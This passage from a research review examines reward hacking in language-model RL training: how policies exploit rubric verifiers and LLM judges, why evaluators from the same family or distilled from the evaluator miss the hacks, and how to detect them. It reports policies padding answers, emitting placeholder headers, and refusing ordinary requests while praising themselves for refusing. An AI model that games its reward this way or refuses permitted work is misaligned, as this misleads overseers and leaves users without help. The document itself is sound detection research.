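Measuring γ takes more than 500,000 scored responses per reward model, so the researchers looked for a smaller test that predicts it. All 16 designs they tried check whether a reward model scores correct solutions above incorrect ones. The design used in RewardBench pairs one solution written by a person with one incorrect solution from a version of GPT-4. Scores on it explained about 3 percent of the variation in γ. Scores on the best design explained 94 percent. That design used three correct and three incorrect solutions from a variety of models, and a reward model succeeded only if it scored every correct solution above every incorrect one.

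The difference is probably because length gives away the answer in the easy test. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could do well by preferring short answers. Two judges could agree on nearly every pair in such a test only because both prefer the shorter solution.

Kim, Kang and colleagues warn against treating γ as the goal. The designs that predicted γ best were somewhat worse at predicting how well PPO-trained policies would perform. Their evidence is strongest for math, and the relationship was not statistically significant in a smaller test on safety prompts.

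The two studies differ on how useful ordinary accuracy is, probably because Wen and colleagues' reward models varied mainly in how noisy their labels were. The 14 open models differed in many other ways, including their base models and training data, which a single accuracy score can't fully capture. Accuracy can mislead even when comparing closely related models, as the more accurate of Raychev and colleagues' two checkpoints trained the worse policy. Liu and colleagues' distilled judges agreed closely with their gold evaluator, yet policies trained against the judges learned to exploit both.

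### Agreement across prompts and within them

Two judges' scores can also correlate highly just because both give higher scores on prompts that get better answers. This kind of agreement doesn't help choose between answers to the same prompt, and it doesn't affect GRPO training, which subtracts each prompt's average reward.

Landesberg's Chatbot Arena study, in which the overall correlation was 0.47 and the correlation within prompts 0.27, shows how lopsided the mixture can be. Differences between prompts made up 74 percent of the variance in the judge's scores and 81 percent of the variance in the reference labels. The overall correlation is a weighted sum of the correlations between and within prompts, and the weight on the second is

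√(0.26 × 0.19) = 0.22

Multiplying by 0.27 gives 0.06. So only about 0.06 of the 0.47 came from telling apart answers to the same prompt.

The pattern held for all five judges that Landesberg compared on a smaller sample. The last column is the share of the possible improvement that each judge captured when picking the best of four answers.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within prompts | Improvement captured |
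|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Easy comparisons inflate the figure further. Adding one deliberately unhelpful answer per prompt raised the overall correlation in the main study from 0.47 to 0.82 without any change to the judge. Ties also hide weakness. The judge, GPT-5, used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67 percent of pairs, so many of its choices were effectively random.

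In reinforcement learning, all the answers to a prompt come from one policy and may be hard to tell apart. Landesberg ran a pilot under similar conditions, with four answers from a single model to each of 24 prompts. The overall correlation was 0.70, but the judge captured only 2 percent of the possible improvement. That figure could easily be far off, because the sample is tiny and another language model supplied the reference labels. Landesberg also didn't train any policies, so we can still only guess how much a weak within-prompt signal harms training.

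### What a report of agreement should state

A 92 percent agreement rate between two judges is informative once it comes with a count of the mistakes they share. Getting that count requires people or an exact checker to label some of the answers. The report should then give how often both judges were wrong and how often both would be wrong if their errors were independent. The sample needn't be large, since Kohli's estimates stabilized after 200 to 300 items. If the answers have no clear right grade, the report should give the number of human labels per item and a separate result for the items on which people mostly agreed.

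A report of agreement between judges should also state where the answers came from. Agreement on benchmark pairs or on the starting policy's answers is measured before optimization, and only answers from the trained policy can show whether the judges still agree afterward. For numerical scores, the relevant measures are the correlation between the judges' scores for answers of similar quality to the same prompt, and the share of ties.

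A useful report on the two judges at the start of this section would say: "The judges gave the same verdict on 92 of 100 answers from the final policy. Both were wrong on 20 of the 100. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to be wrong on about 6."

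## Is an evaluator from another family enough?

Developers who worry that two judges share mistakes can bring in a judge from another company. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this, and it largely worked. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions, using rewards from one of two OpenAI models, and checked the resulting policies with a panel of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

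Every question came with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria such as naming at least three symptoms. A verifier decided which criteria a response met, and the reward was those criteria's share of the total weight. On the untrained model's responses, the weaker verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of the medical criteria and 76 percent of the science criteria. The stronger verifier, gpt-oss-120b, agreed on 92 percent of each.

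With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the training reward rose steeply for both the medical and science policies. The panel's reward for the medical policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. Its reward for the science policy rose from 0.30 to 0.35 by step 200 and stayed there. With gpt-oss-120b as the verifier, the training reward and the panel's reward stayed close throughout.

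### The exploitation rate

The gap between the two rewards includes disagreements that existed before training. To isolate what training adds, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at new credits, which are criteria that the verifier credited at one checkpoint but not at the previous one, 25 steps earlier.

exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all new credits)

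If the verifier newly credits 200 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 80 of them, the rate is 40 percent.

| Verifier | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, about two thirds of the new credit was for answers no panel member would have credited. A larger policy didn't help. With 14B and 32B policies, that share again began near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points.

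The rate can rise even if the policy exploits no more criteria than before. Once real improvement runs out, fewer new credits are deserved, so the same number of undeserved credits makes up a larger share. The fall in the panel's reward for the medical policy is better evidence of harm.

The rate counts an exploit only when every panel member rejects the criterion, so any one member can keep an exploit out of the count. GPT-5.4, one of the panel members, comes from the same developer as both verifiers. If it makes the same mistake as GPT-4o-mini and accepts the criterion, the rate omits the exploit even when Gemini and Claude both reject the criterion. Adding a judge can therefore lower the measured rate but never raise it, and a judge from the verifier's family is a likely candidate to lower it wrongly.

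GPT-5.4 probably did not do this often. It was the strictest of the three judges on the untrained model's responses. By the standard of the other two judges, it wrongly accepted 1.0 percent of medical criteria and 1.4 percent of science criteria, compared with 1.5 and 1.8 percent for Claude and 3.8 and 2.7 percent for Gemini. But the untrained model had not yet learned any exploits for GPT-5.4 to miss.

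Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 undeserved credits by type. In 36 percent of them, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some. In 35 percent, the verifier gave credit for something the response never stated. In the other 29 percent, it accepted a related idea or a broadly relevant passage in place of the precise point. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as gpt-oss-120b, but the three types made up nearly the same proportions for both verifiers.

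They conclude that these are general weaknesses of grading with rubrics. That may be right, but both verifiers are OpenAI models, and weaknesses specific to one developer's models would produce the same results. The similar proportions also don't show whether the two verifiers made their mistakes on the same responses. If they did, one would be a poor check on the other.

### A relative can notice too

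The panel's success doesn't show that a judge from another family was necessary. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested their medical policies on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grading the responses. GPT-4.1 is a later model from the developer of GPT-4o-mini, so the two are related, though fairly distantly. GPT-4.1's score for the policy trained against GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost about a fifth of its gain by step 450. The panel's reward had lost about a seventh of its gain by then.

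Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, ran a similar experiment with a single outside judge. They trained Qwen3 policies using GPT-4o-mini's grades as the reward, with rubrics from the same collection. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the policy's responses to benchmark questions outside the training data. On the hardest part of HealthBench, the score Claude gave the 8B policy peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72 percent. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, Claude's score fell about 22 points from its peak of 67.5 percent.

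The benchmark used new questions, and its rubrics shared no criteria with the training rubrics, but GPT-4o-mini was still not a useful check on a policy that had trained against it. SimpleQA's new questions did not make GPT-4o a useful check in Su's run either.

The two studies together give four evaluations of medical policies trained against GPT-4o-mini.

| Evaluator | Relation to GPT-4o-mini | Highest score | Later score |
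|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (Yang and colleagues) | Same model | 72% | No decline |
| GPT-4.1 (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Same developer, later model | 29.3% | 27.7% |
| Panel of three (Mahmoud and colleagues) | One member from the same developer | 37.9% | 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Yang and colleagues) | Different developer | 31.2% | 28.2% |

The policies, questions and rubrics differ between rows, so the sizes of the declines aren't comparable. The directions are still informative, because only the reward model itself failed to detect the decline. GPT-4.1 may have detected it because its errors differ from GPT-4o-mini's or because it makes fewer of them, and either would make it a better check.

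Yang and colleagues argue that if Claude were just a consistently stricter grader, its whole curve would be lower, but it would not fall while the other curve rises. They acknowledge that a judge whose errors change along with the policy could produce the same pattern. At step 600, GPT-4o-mini accepted and Claude rejected 41.5 percent of the medical criteria, while the reverse happened for only 2.5 percent. This imbalance rules out random grading noise as the explanation, but a difference in strictness could still produce it.

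The responses themselves are more convincing evidence. Late in the science run, they consisted mostly of repeated headers and placeholder lists. Every one of these responses hit the length limit, so a developer could have found the problem by counting words.

The remedy in the paper's title leaves a random part of each rubric out of the reward at every step, so that the policy can't rely on any single criterion. With about half of the criteria left out, Claude's average score for the 8B policy over steps 400 to 600 was 30.1 percent instead of 28.2 in medicine, and 57.4 percent instead of 50.4 in science. This slowed overoptimization but didn't stop it, since Claude's science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 with the full rubric. Nearly every configuration had only one training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

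A judge from another family can also be a worse judge. Wang trained the same 0.5B policy against 7B or 8B judges from three families and measured how much the policy fooled each one, again on a scale from 0 (fooled no more than before training) to 1 (fooled completely).

| Judge | Ranks a right answer above a wrong one, before training | How deeply the policy fooled it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.5% | 0.37 |
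| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.2% | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 82.9% | 0.85 |

The judges differed little in ordinary accuracy but much more in how far the policy could fool them. These results are for judges under direct attack, which an evaluator doesn't face. Still, a developer who replaced a Qwen evaluator with an OLMo one just to change families might get a judge that is easier to fool.

### When the judges share a rubric

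Mahmoud and colleagues' panel missed a problem in one of the runs that had looked healthy. In the medical run with gpt-oss-120b as the verifier, the panel's three judges preferred the trained policy's response to the untrained model's on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubrics. Without the rubrics, the same judges preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4 percent.

The judges also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities without the rubrics. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. The average response grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

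The rubrics probably encouraged this. About 90 percent of their weight was for including something, and less than 9 percent was for avoiding errors or other faults. Listing the facts a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way an answer could be wrong or padded. GPT-4.1 also failed to detect the problem when it graded with HealthBench's rubrics, even though they put 22.5 percent of their weight on avoiding faults. The score it gave this policy rose from 0.21 to 0.32 and stayed there.

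The rubric is a source of shared error here, even though it isn't part of any model. The verifier and the panel both followed it, so removing it helped, while replacing a panel member with a model from yet another company would not have.

Without the rubric, GPT-5.4, which is related to the verifier, gpt-oss-120b, was at least as good a check as the judges from other families. It preferred the untrained model on 73.0 percent of prompts, compared with 72.4 percent for Gemini and 68.0 percent for Claude. This is one of the few direct comparisons of related and unrelated judges on a trained policy, but it covers only one run, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed how closely GPT-5.4 and gpt-oss-120b are related.

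No people compared the trained policy with the untrained model, so the judges may have been too harsh on long answers. Mahmoud and colleagues did compare the judges with medical and science experts, but on a different task, deciding whether responses from older GPT-4 models met particular criteria. Each score below is the average of a judge's performance on passes and its performance on fails, and 100 is perfect.

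| Grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Individual panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| Panel, failing a criterion only if all three reject it | 80.5 | 80.3 |

By this measure, gpt-oss-120b is as good a grader as the panel members. When the panel rejects credit that gpt-oss-120b gave, the panel could be wrong, so part of the 15 to 28 percent exploitation rate may not be exploitation. The three judges together also did no better than one of them alone. Requiring unanimity makes the panel more lenient, which could hide some benefit, but we would expect the same result if the members shared most of their mistakes, as capable models from different companies often do.

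### How a policy fooled an outside evaluator

The clearest failure of an outside evaluator comes from an experiment by Liu and colleagues, who used Qwen3 judges as reward models and gpt-oss-120b as the gold evaluator. The gold evaluator scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and Qwen3 models with 1.7B to 14B parameters learned to reproduce the scores. Liu and colleagues then used these judges to train three small policies, one of Meta's Llama models and two Qwen models, for up to 1,200 steps.

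Some of the judges gave a score without reasoning first. Most policies trained against these judges eventually earned the top score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b, the outside evaluator, rose and then fell. This happened with judges of all four sizes (1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B). Larger judges delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak, but neither a larger judge nor a KL penalty prevented it. In all of these runs, the outside evaluator's scores revealed the overoptimization.

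The distilled judges were trained first to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and then, with GRPO, to match its scores. When policies were trained against the 4B and 8B judges, the gold score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, a little like the sudden jump in Su's run.

Liu and colleagues read 100 responses from a Llama policy and found that, throughout the sample, it declined ordinary requests and then praised itself for declining. They rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to warn against this behavior, but it still gave these poor responses high scores.

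Gupta and Joshi say the hacking moved from the training judge to the gold evaluator, and they list protecting the evaluator as one of the field's open problems.

### Did the judge inherit the flaw?

One possible explanation is that gpt-oss-120b approves of refusals too readily, and the Qwen3 judges learned the same weakness from its written reasoning.

Another possibility is that the distilled judges had become very good copies of the gold evaluator. Lyu and colleagues showed that a policy tends to exploit whichever flaw it finds most easily. An ordinary Qwen3 judge has many flaws that gpt-oss-120b lacks, so the policy exploits one of those and the gold score falls. If training removes enough of those flaws, the policy can raise its reward only by writing better responses or by exploiting flaws the two models share. Distillation would then matter only because it makes a good copy, and any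 other way of making one would lead to the same failure.

The copy explanation doesn't fit well if agreement on ordinary responses measures how good a copy is. The table gives each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b as Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100.

| Qwen3 judge | What it learned from gpt-oss-120b | Agreement | Did gpt-oss-120b expose the policies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | Scores | 87.8 | Yes |
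| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | Scores and written rubrics | 89.7 | Yes |
| 4B, reasoning | Scores | 85.1 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning | Scores | 86.0 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning | Scores and medium-length reasoning | 86.0 | In part |
| 4B, reasoning | Scores and long reasoning | 85.9 | No |
| 8B, reasoning | Scores and long reasoning | 89.3 | No |

The 14B judge with rubrics agreed with gpt-oss-120b more than any other judge did, yet gpt-oss-120b detected overoptimization in the policies trained against that judge. The 4B judge that had learned from long reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b less than either 14B judge did, but gpt-oss-120b overrated the policies trained against it. Two 8B judges had the same agreement, 86.0, but gpt-oss-120b gave higher scores to the policies trained against the one that had imitated some reasoning.

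But agreement on ordinary responses may be the wrong measure, because a judge could match gpt-oss-120b closely on those and poorly on the strange responses that a policy discovers during training. Imitating long reasoning may improve the match on the strange responses. The two explanations would then be nearly the same, because the judge would have acquired the flaw by learning to reason the way gpt-oss-120b does.

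Distillation alone was not enough, either. With a distilled 1.7B judge, the gold score still declined, though less than with a 1.7B judge that didn't reason. An 8B judge that had imitated only very short reasoning, averaging 43 tokens instead of 982, also left the policies trained against it open to overoptimization. So the judge apparently needed both longer reasoning to imitate and enough capacity to learn from it.

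Training a policy against gpt-oss-120b, with no student in between, would show how easily the policy finds the flaw. Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the stronger verifier come close to this test, and those policies learned to write long, thorough answers instead of refusals. That weakens the idea that a policy optimizing against gpt-oss-120b will always find this exploit. However, Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics asked for specific facts, which a refusal can't supply, and their runs ended before step 500, earlier than the sharp rise in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

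### Scores are a weaker tie than reasoning

Liu and colleagues trained all of their fine-tuned judges on gpt-oss-120b's scores, but gpt-oss-120b missed the hacking only when they had also trained the judges on its reasoning. Training on an evaluator's scores was therefore not enough by itself to make that evaluator miss the hacking.

This fits the earlier case of the 7B Qwen verifier, which learned from the 72B model's grades without picking up the larger model's tendency to overrate empty answers. A model can learn an error from labels only if the labeled examples contain some trace of it. If a reward model overrates false refusals, its scores for ordinary responses may contain little trace of that error, since few of those responses would be false refusals.

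Written reasoning can convey more information because it shows which considerations the evaluator weighs and how it assesses them. A student can apply that pattern to responses unlike any in its training data. This plausibly explains the difference, though Liu and colleagues did not test it directly.

Which model a judge was distilled from also matters more than whether it was distilled at all. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), Qwen3-8B learned its reasoning from a 235B model in the same series. The 8B judge that Liu and colleagues trained without further distillation started from Qwen3-8B, so it was also a distilled model, but its teacher was the 235B model rather than the evaluator.

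The tie can also be partial. In Li and colleagues' experiments on preference leakage, a judge's bias toward a student model grew with the share of the student's training text that the judge had written. The students were policies, not judges, but the result suggests that mixing some of an evaluator's output into training data creates a weaker version of the same problem.

A developer who wants to use an outside model as an evaluator therefore has to keep that model's reasoning out of the reward model's training data, or find another evaluator afterward.

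### The exploit also fooled GPT-4.1

Liu and colleagues next tested the policies on Arena-Hard, where a judge, in this case GPT-4.1, compares each response with one from a baseline model. The Llama policy trained against the distilled 4B judge scored 89.6 percent on creative writing, between Google's Gemini 2.5 (85.2 percent) and OpenAI's o3 (92.4 percent). On the benchmark's hard prompts, which include software and math problems, it scored 39.1 percent. Even that is suspiciously high for an 8B model, since the much larger Qwen2.5-72B scored 9.2 percent.

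The difference between the two scores may come from the grading instructions. GPT-4.1 had to write its own answer before comparing the responses on hard prompts, but not on creative writing. Having its own answer might make a refusal look worse. Writing an answer first offers only limited protection, though. Another Llama policy, trained against a distilled 8B judge that compared pairs of responses, learned a different trick and scored 90.8 percent on creative writing and 86.2 percent on hard prompts.

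Arena-Hard uses different questions, a different grading format and a different judge from the training set-up, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the exploits also work on other language-model judges. But they tested only one other judge, and both judges, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, are OpenAI models. *LLMs4All* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained the gpt-oss series using methods informed by its internal models, such as o3, but doesn't say how much gpt-oss-120b has in common with GPT-4.1.

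Shared safety training is one possible link. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* notes that OpenAI taught gpt-oss-20b, the smaller model in the series, to reason about safety policies before answering. A judge trained this way might readily accept a refusal as proper. If gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 had similar training, the exploit could rely on a weakness specific to OpenAI's models. It could also rely on a weakness of language-model judges in general, since many developers train their models to refuse some requests.

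The exploit transferred less well from the Qwen policies trained against distilled judges, which scored lower on Arena-Hard than the Llama policy did. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the different starting models.

Arena-Hard also supports Gemini 2.5 as a judge, but Liu and colleagues used only GPT-4.1, because its versions are more stable and its results easier to reproduce. Rescoring the same responses with Gemini would have shown whether a judge from outside OpenAI also overrates the false refusals.

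## What independence does an evaluator need, and how can it be tested?

Liu and colleagues' gold evaluator came from a different developer than their reward models and still overrated some of the policies, so using a different developer's model doesn't guarantee independence. A developer needs an evaluator whose errors correlate only weakly with the reward model's errors on the trained policy's outputs. Afrin and Shihab recommend the same standard for choosing a panel of judges. They advise measuring the errors that judges share on the policy's outputs rather than relying on categories such as "different provider".

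The evaluator also has to be reasonably accurate. One that guessed at random would be independent of the reward model but would not measure quality. Gupta and Joshi report that on the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items, 18 judges had balanced accuracies between 56 and 85 percent, where guessing gives 50. A developer who chose the least accurate judge for its unusual mistakes would learn very little from it.

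### What a developer can separate

Two scorers can share preference labels, a base model, a teacher, a rubric and a method of checking. Separating each of these removes a different kind of shared error.

Separate preference labels protect against the original labelers' tastes, such as the slight preference for long summaries that the T5 reward models exaggerated. The separate labels have to come from different people, or from people following different instructions, because randomly splitting one set of labels leaves the same tastes in both halves.

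A separate base model protects against preferences that come from pretraining, such as those that Christian and colleagues traced to Llama and Gemma.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) evaluated policies that had each been trained on rubric-based rewards from one judge. GPT-4o-mini, the sibling evaluator, graded the policies' saved responses on HealthBench. GLM-5.3-Flash, an outside evaluator from another model family, then graded the same responses with the same grading prompt.

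| Judge that supplied the reward | Score from GPT-4o-mini | Score from GLM-5.3-Flash | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.54 | 28.47 | 5.07 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.89 | 30.80 | 3.09 |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.95 | 29.00 | 1.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.64 | 28.45 | 1.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.81 | 33.15 | 0.66 |

The two policies trained against GPT judges had the largest score drops when the grader changed from GPT-4o-mini to GLM. If GLM were simply stricter, all five scores should have dropped by similar amounts, so the pattern suggests that GPT-4o-mini overrates what a policy learns from a GPT judge. The policy trained against its sibling, GPT-4o (first row), dropped even more than the one trained against GPT-4o-mini itself. The GPT-4o policy scores 2.6 points higher than the Qwen3 policy under GPT-4o-mini but half a point lower under GLM. The comparison has only one policy per judge and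 no measure of true quality, so it can't show how much of the 5-point drop was false gain.

A separate teacher matters because a reward model that learns to imitate an evaluator's reasoning can also learn the evaluator's weaknesses. This apparently happened with Liu and colleagues' distilled judges.

Evaluating with a different rubric, or with none, protects against gaps in the training rubric. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, judges that graded without the rubric tended to prefer the untrained model. Even the policy they rated highest won only 37.6 percent of comparisons with its own untrained version. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) treats the training rubric's score as uninformative because training is bound to raise it. Two judges therefore rescored its policies without the rubric, and the gains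 remained.

Finally, a developer can use a check that doesn't rely on a language model, such as a text match, a unit test or a word count. These checks don't reward confident prose or tidy headers, so they guard against errors that most language models share. But each measures only a narrow part of quality.

Some recent projects use different models for reward and evaluation but draw both from the same family. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026), Qwen3-8B supplies the reward and Qwen3-32B grades the final policies. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes gpt-oss-120b as an external grader, although some of the paper's policies were trained against gpt-oss-20b.

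*Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) is more careful, leaving its reward judge, DeepSeek-V4-flash, off the final panel of three judges. But the panel includes DeepSeek-V4-pro, which is from the same family as the reward judge and also wrote the examples that the policy first learned from. The paper correctly points out that one vote can't decide an item alone, since two of three are needed, but the DeepSeek vote still settles every item on which the other two judges disagree.

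### Why the evaluator must stay out of training decisions

An evaluator can start out independent and lose its independence through use. Suppose a developer saves ten equally good checkpoints and keeps the one the evaluator scores highest, which is in effect best-of-10 selection against the evaluator. If the evaluator's errors vary between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner's score will be about 3 points too high on average, because the highest of ten draws from a bell curve lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean.

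Some of this inflation comes from the particular test questions, and testing on fresh questions removes that part. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured it in loops that repeatedly generated candidates and selected among them by score. After 19 rounds, the gain on the selection questions exceeded the gain on 300 fresh questions by 10.8 points when the loop selected on 16 questions, 6.1 points with 64 and 1.8 points with 256.

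An evaluator's preferences persist when it scores answers to new questions. If it overrates headers and the winning checkpoint uses the most headers, that checkpoint's score will be too high on any set of questions, and only a different evaluator can reveal the error.

Statistical corrections for selection also have limits. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) finds that correcting leaderboard scores reduces their inflation but leaves nearly tied models hard to rank. Neighboring checkpoints of one run are often nearly tied, so they may be hard to rank even after correction.

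Discarding failed runs has a similar effect. Suppose every training run produces a hacked policy and the evaluator catches 60 percent of them. A developer who retrains after each alarm has a 78 percent chance of getting a pass within three runs (1 − 0.6³), and the policy that passes has a hack the evaluator misses. Adjusting the KL penalty or the grading prompt until the evaluator's score improves has the same effect, but more slowly.

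*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* uses an evaluator from the reward model's own family, but it rightly keeps the evaluator's scores from ever affecting the reward, the choice of responses or the policy updates. A developer who needs an evaluator to choose checkpoints can use one for that and reserve another to grade the final policy once.

### Planting a flaw

One way to learn whether an evaluator notices hacking is to cause some on purpose. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL for this. One judge scores each response normally, and a second judge looks for a planted feature, such as self-praise:

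reward = normal score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The policy trains on the sum of the normal score and the bonus, but the researchers record the two separately. They date the start of hacking to the step at which the gap between the sum and the normal score has grown and the feature has become common among high-scoring responses.

The researchers planted four features (particular words, a warm closing tone, self-praise and a rigid format) in each of two datasets, one of general instructions and one of health questions. The policy was Qwen3-4B and both judges were Qwen3.5-27B. The policy exploited six of the eight planted features, starting between step 68 and step 478. It generally began exploiting a feature sooner if that feature already tended to appear in good answers early in training. A trial that stopped at step 100 would have included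 only two of the six hacks.

The table shows which outside benchmarks would have revealed a problem. It gives the difference in points between each hacked policy's score and the score of a policy trained on the same data without a planted flaw. The first benchmark is IFBench for the instruction data and HealthBench for the health data.

| Training data and planted flaw | Benchmark for the trained skill | Arena-Hard |
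|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | −9.6 | +2.0 |
| Instructions, particular words | −6.0 | +1.0 |
| Instructions, format | −6.0 | −1.5 |
| Health, self-praise | −11.3 | −2.1 |
| Health, particular words | −3.0 | −0.1 |
| Health, tone | −4.2 | +0.1 |

Scores on the benchmark for the trained skill fell in all six cases, but scores on Arena-Hard, which uses a language-model judge, did not fall in four of them (counting a change of 0.1 as none). Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge gave higher scores to the habits the policies had picked up. The damage could also have been limited to the trained skill, which Arena-Hard doesn't measure.

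Planting a flaw only in the reward model can make a sibling look like a better evaluator than it is, because the sibling has no special reason to share that flaw. In a fairer test, the developer would plant the flaw earlier in training, for example by adding preference pairs that favor self-praise to the data that both models learn from. The developer would then train a policy against the reward model and see whether the sibling's score for the policy falls.

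Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that searches training logs for hacking. It can see the prompts, responses, rubrics and total reward, but not the separate bonus. It compares early responses with late ones, proposes what changed, counts how often the new behavior appears at the steps in between, and reports when the hacking began. The agent flagged all six hacked runs, and its best version's estimate of the starting step was off by 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor that examined a few responses from one step at a time missed three of the six.

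The agent ran on Qwen models, the same family as the judges that supplied the reward. An evaluator from the same family can evidently help find changes in behavior, at least if it doesn't share the judges' flaw. But Wang and colleagues don't report how often the agent raises an alarm on clean runs, so it's hard to know how much to trust its alarms.

### Changing the style and keeping the content

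A developer can also test an evaluator without training a new policy. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) propose an "evaluator stress test" which, as Afrin and Shihab describe it, makes controlled changes to outputs to separate gains due to content from those due to exploitable features.

For a language model, the developer could take answers from the trained policy and rewrite them without the suspected style, such as headers or self-praise, while keeping every factual claim. After someone checks that the content is the same, the reward model and the evaluator each grade both versions. If the reward model's score rose by 10 points during training and falls by 6 after the rewriting, more than half of the gain depended on style.

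Comparing the two scorers is more useful. If the rewriting leaves true quality unchanged, any change in a score is a change in its error. A sibling whose score also drops by 6 points shares the reward model's bias toward that style, and one whose score stays the same doesn't. Scores alone can't reveal shared error, so this test depends on the developer's assumption that the style has no value of its own.

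That assumption can fail because headers sometimes help readers. The rewriting can also change more than the style, as may have happened when GPT-4o reformatted answers for Su. The test covers only the styles someone thinks to change.

Anyone using such a test as an alarm needs to know its precision (the share of flagged answers that are hacks) and its recall (the share of hacks it flags). Measuring either requires a sample of answers labeled by people.

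### Estimating shared error with two measures of quality

A more general approach is to compare the reward model and the sibling with an outside measure of quality. As in Afrin and Shihab's audit, though, mistakes in that measure can look like errors the two models share. In the earlier notation, the reward model's score is q + c + u and the sibling's is q + c + v, where c is the error they share. Suppose the outside measure is q + a, where a is its own error. Subtracting it from each score gives

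reward model's estimated error = c + u − a

sibling's estimated error = c + v − a

Both lines contain −a, so if a is unrelated to the models' errors, the covariance of the two lines (how much they vary together) is Var(c) + Var(a), when it should be Var(c).

Afrin and Shihab's solution is to use a second outside measure, q + b, for one of the two models:

reward model's estimated error = c + u − a

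sibling's estimated error = c + v − b

If a and b are unrelated to each other and to the models' errors, the covariance is now exactly Var(c). Comparing the reward model with both measures in the same way gives the variance of its total error.

Suppose the two models' errors each have a variance of 1, of which 0.3 is shared, so the true error correlation is 0.3. If the outside measure's error also has a variance of 1, using it alone gives an estimated correlation of (0.3 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 0.65. Using two such measures gives 0.3. A developer with only one measure would wrongly conclude that the sibling is a poor check.

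The correction still can't detect an error that both outside measures share with the models, because subtraction removes it. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend measures that work in different ways, such as an exact answer check and a separate judge. They warn that different checkpoint names don't make two closely related language models independent measures.

They also tried to get a guarantee out of this method, in the form of an upper limit on the variance of a panel's error that holds with 97.5 percent confidence. They tested it on grade-school math problems, with an exact answer check and a Llama-based reward model as the two measures. The upper limit is the estimated variance plus a safety margin, which for their score ranges is

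margin = 4 × √(log 40 / 2m)

Here m is the number of problems, each with a pair of responses. With 80 pairs the margin is 0.61, far larger than the typical estimated variance of about 0.017, so the guarantee was valid but useless. Reducing the margin to 0.017 would take about 100,000 pairs. A plain estimate without the guarantee should need far fewer, as Kohli's did.

### A signal from the policy itself

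Some warning signs don't require a second judge. Mahmoud and colleagues propose one called the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten responses to each of 300 questions. They then calculate how probable the policy finds those same responses with the rubric in the prompt and without it:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

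For example, if the averages are −0.8 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.3. A gap near zero means the policy already answers ordinary questions much as it would with the rubric. If training is working, the gap should keep shrinking.

The gap correlated with the panel's reward at between 0.91 and 0.97 in each of the four main runs. Two quantities that both rise during training will correlate somewhat anyway, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's reward in every run, while the training reward peaked at or near the end. In medical runs with policies of three sizes, stopping where the gap peaked lost at most 0.13 percent of the panel's reward, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 percent for stopping where the training reward peaked.

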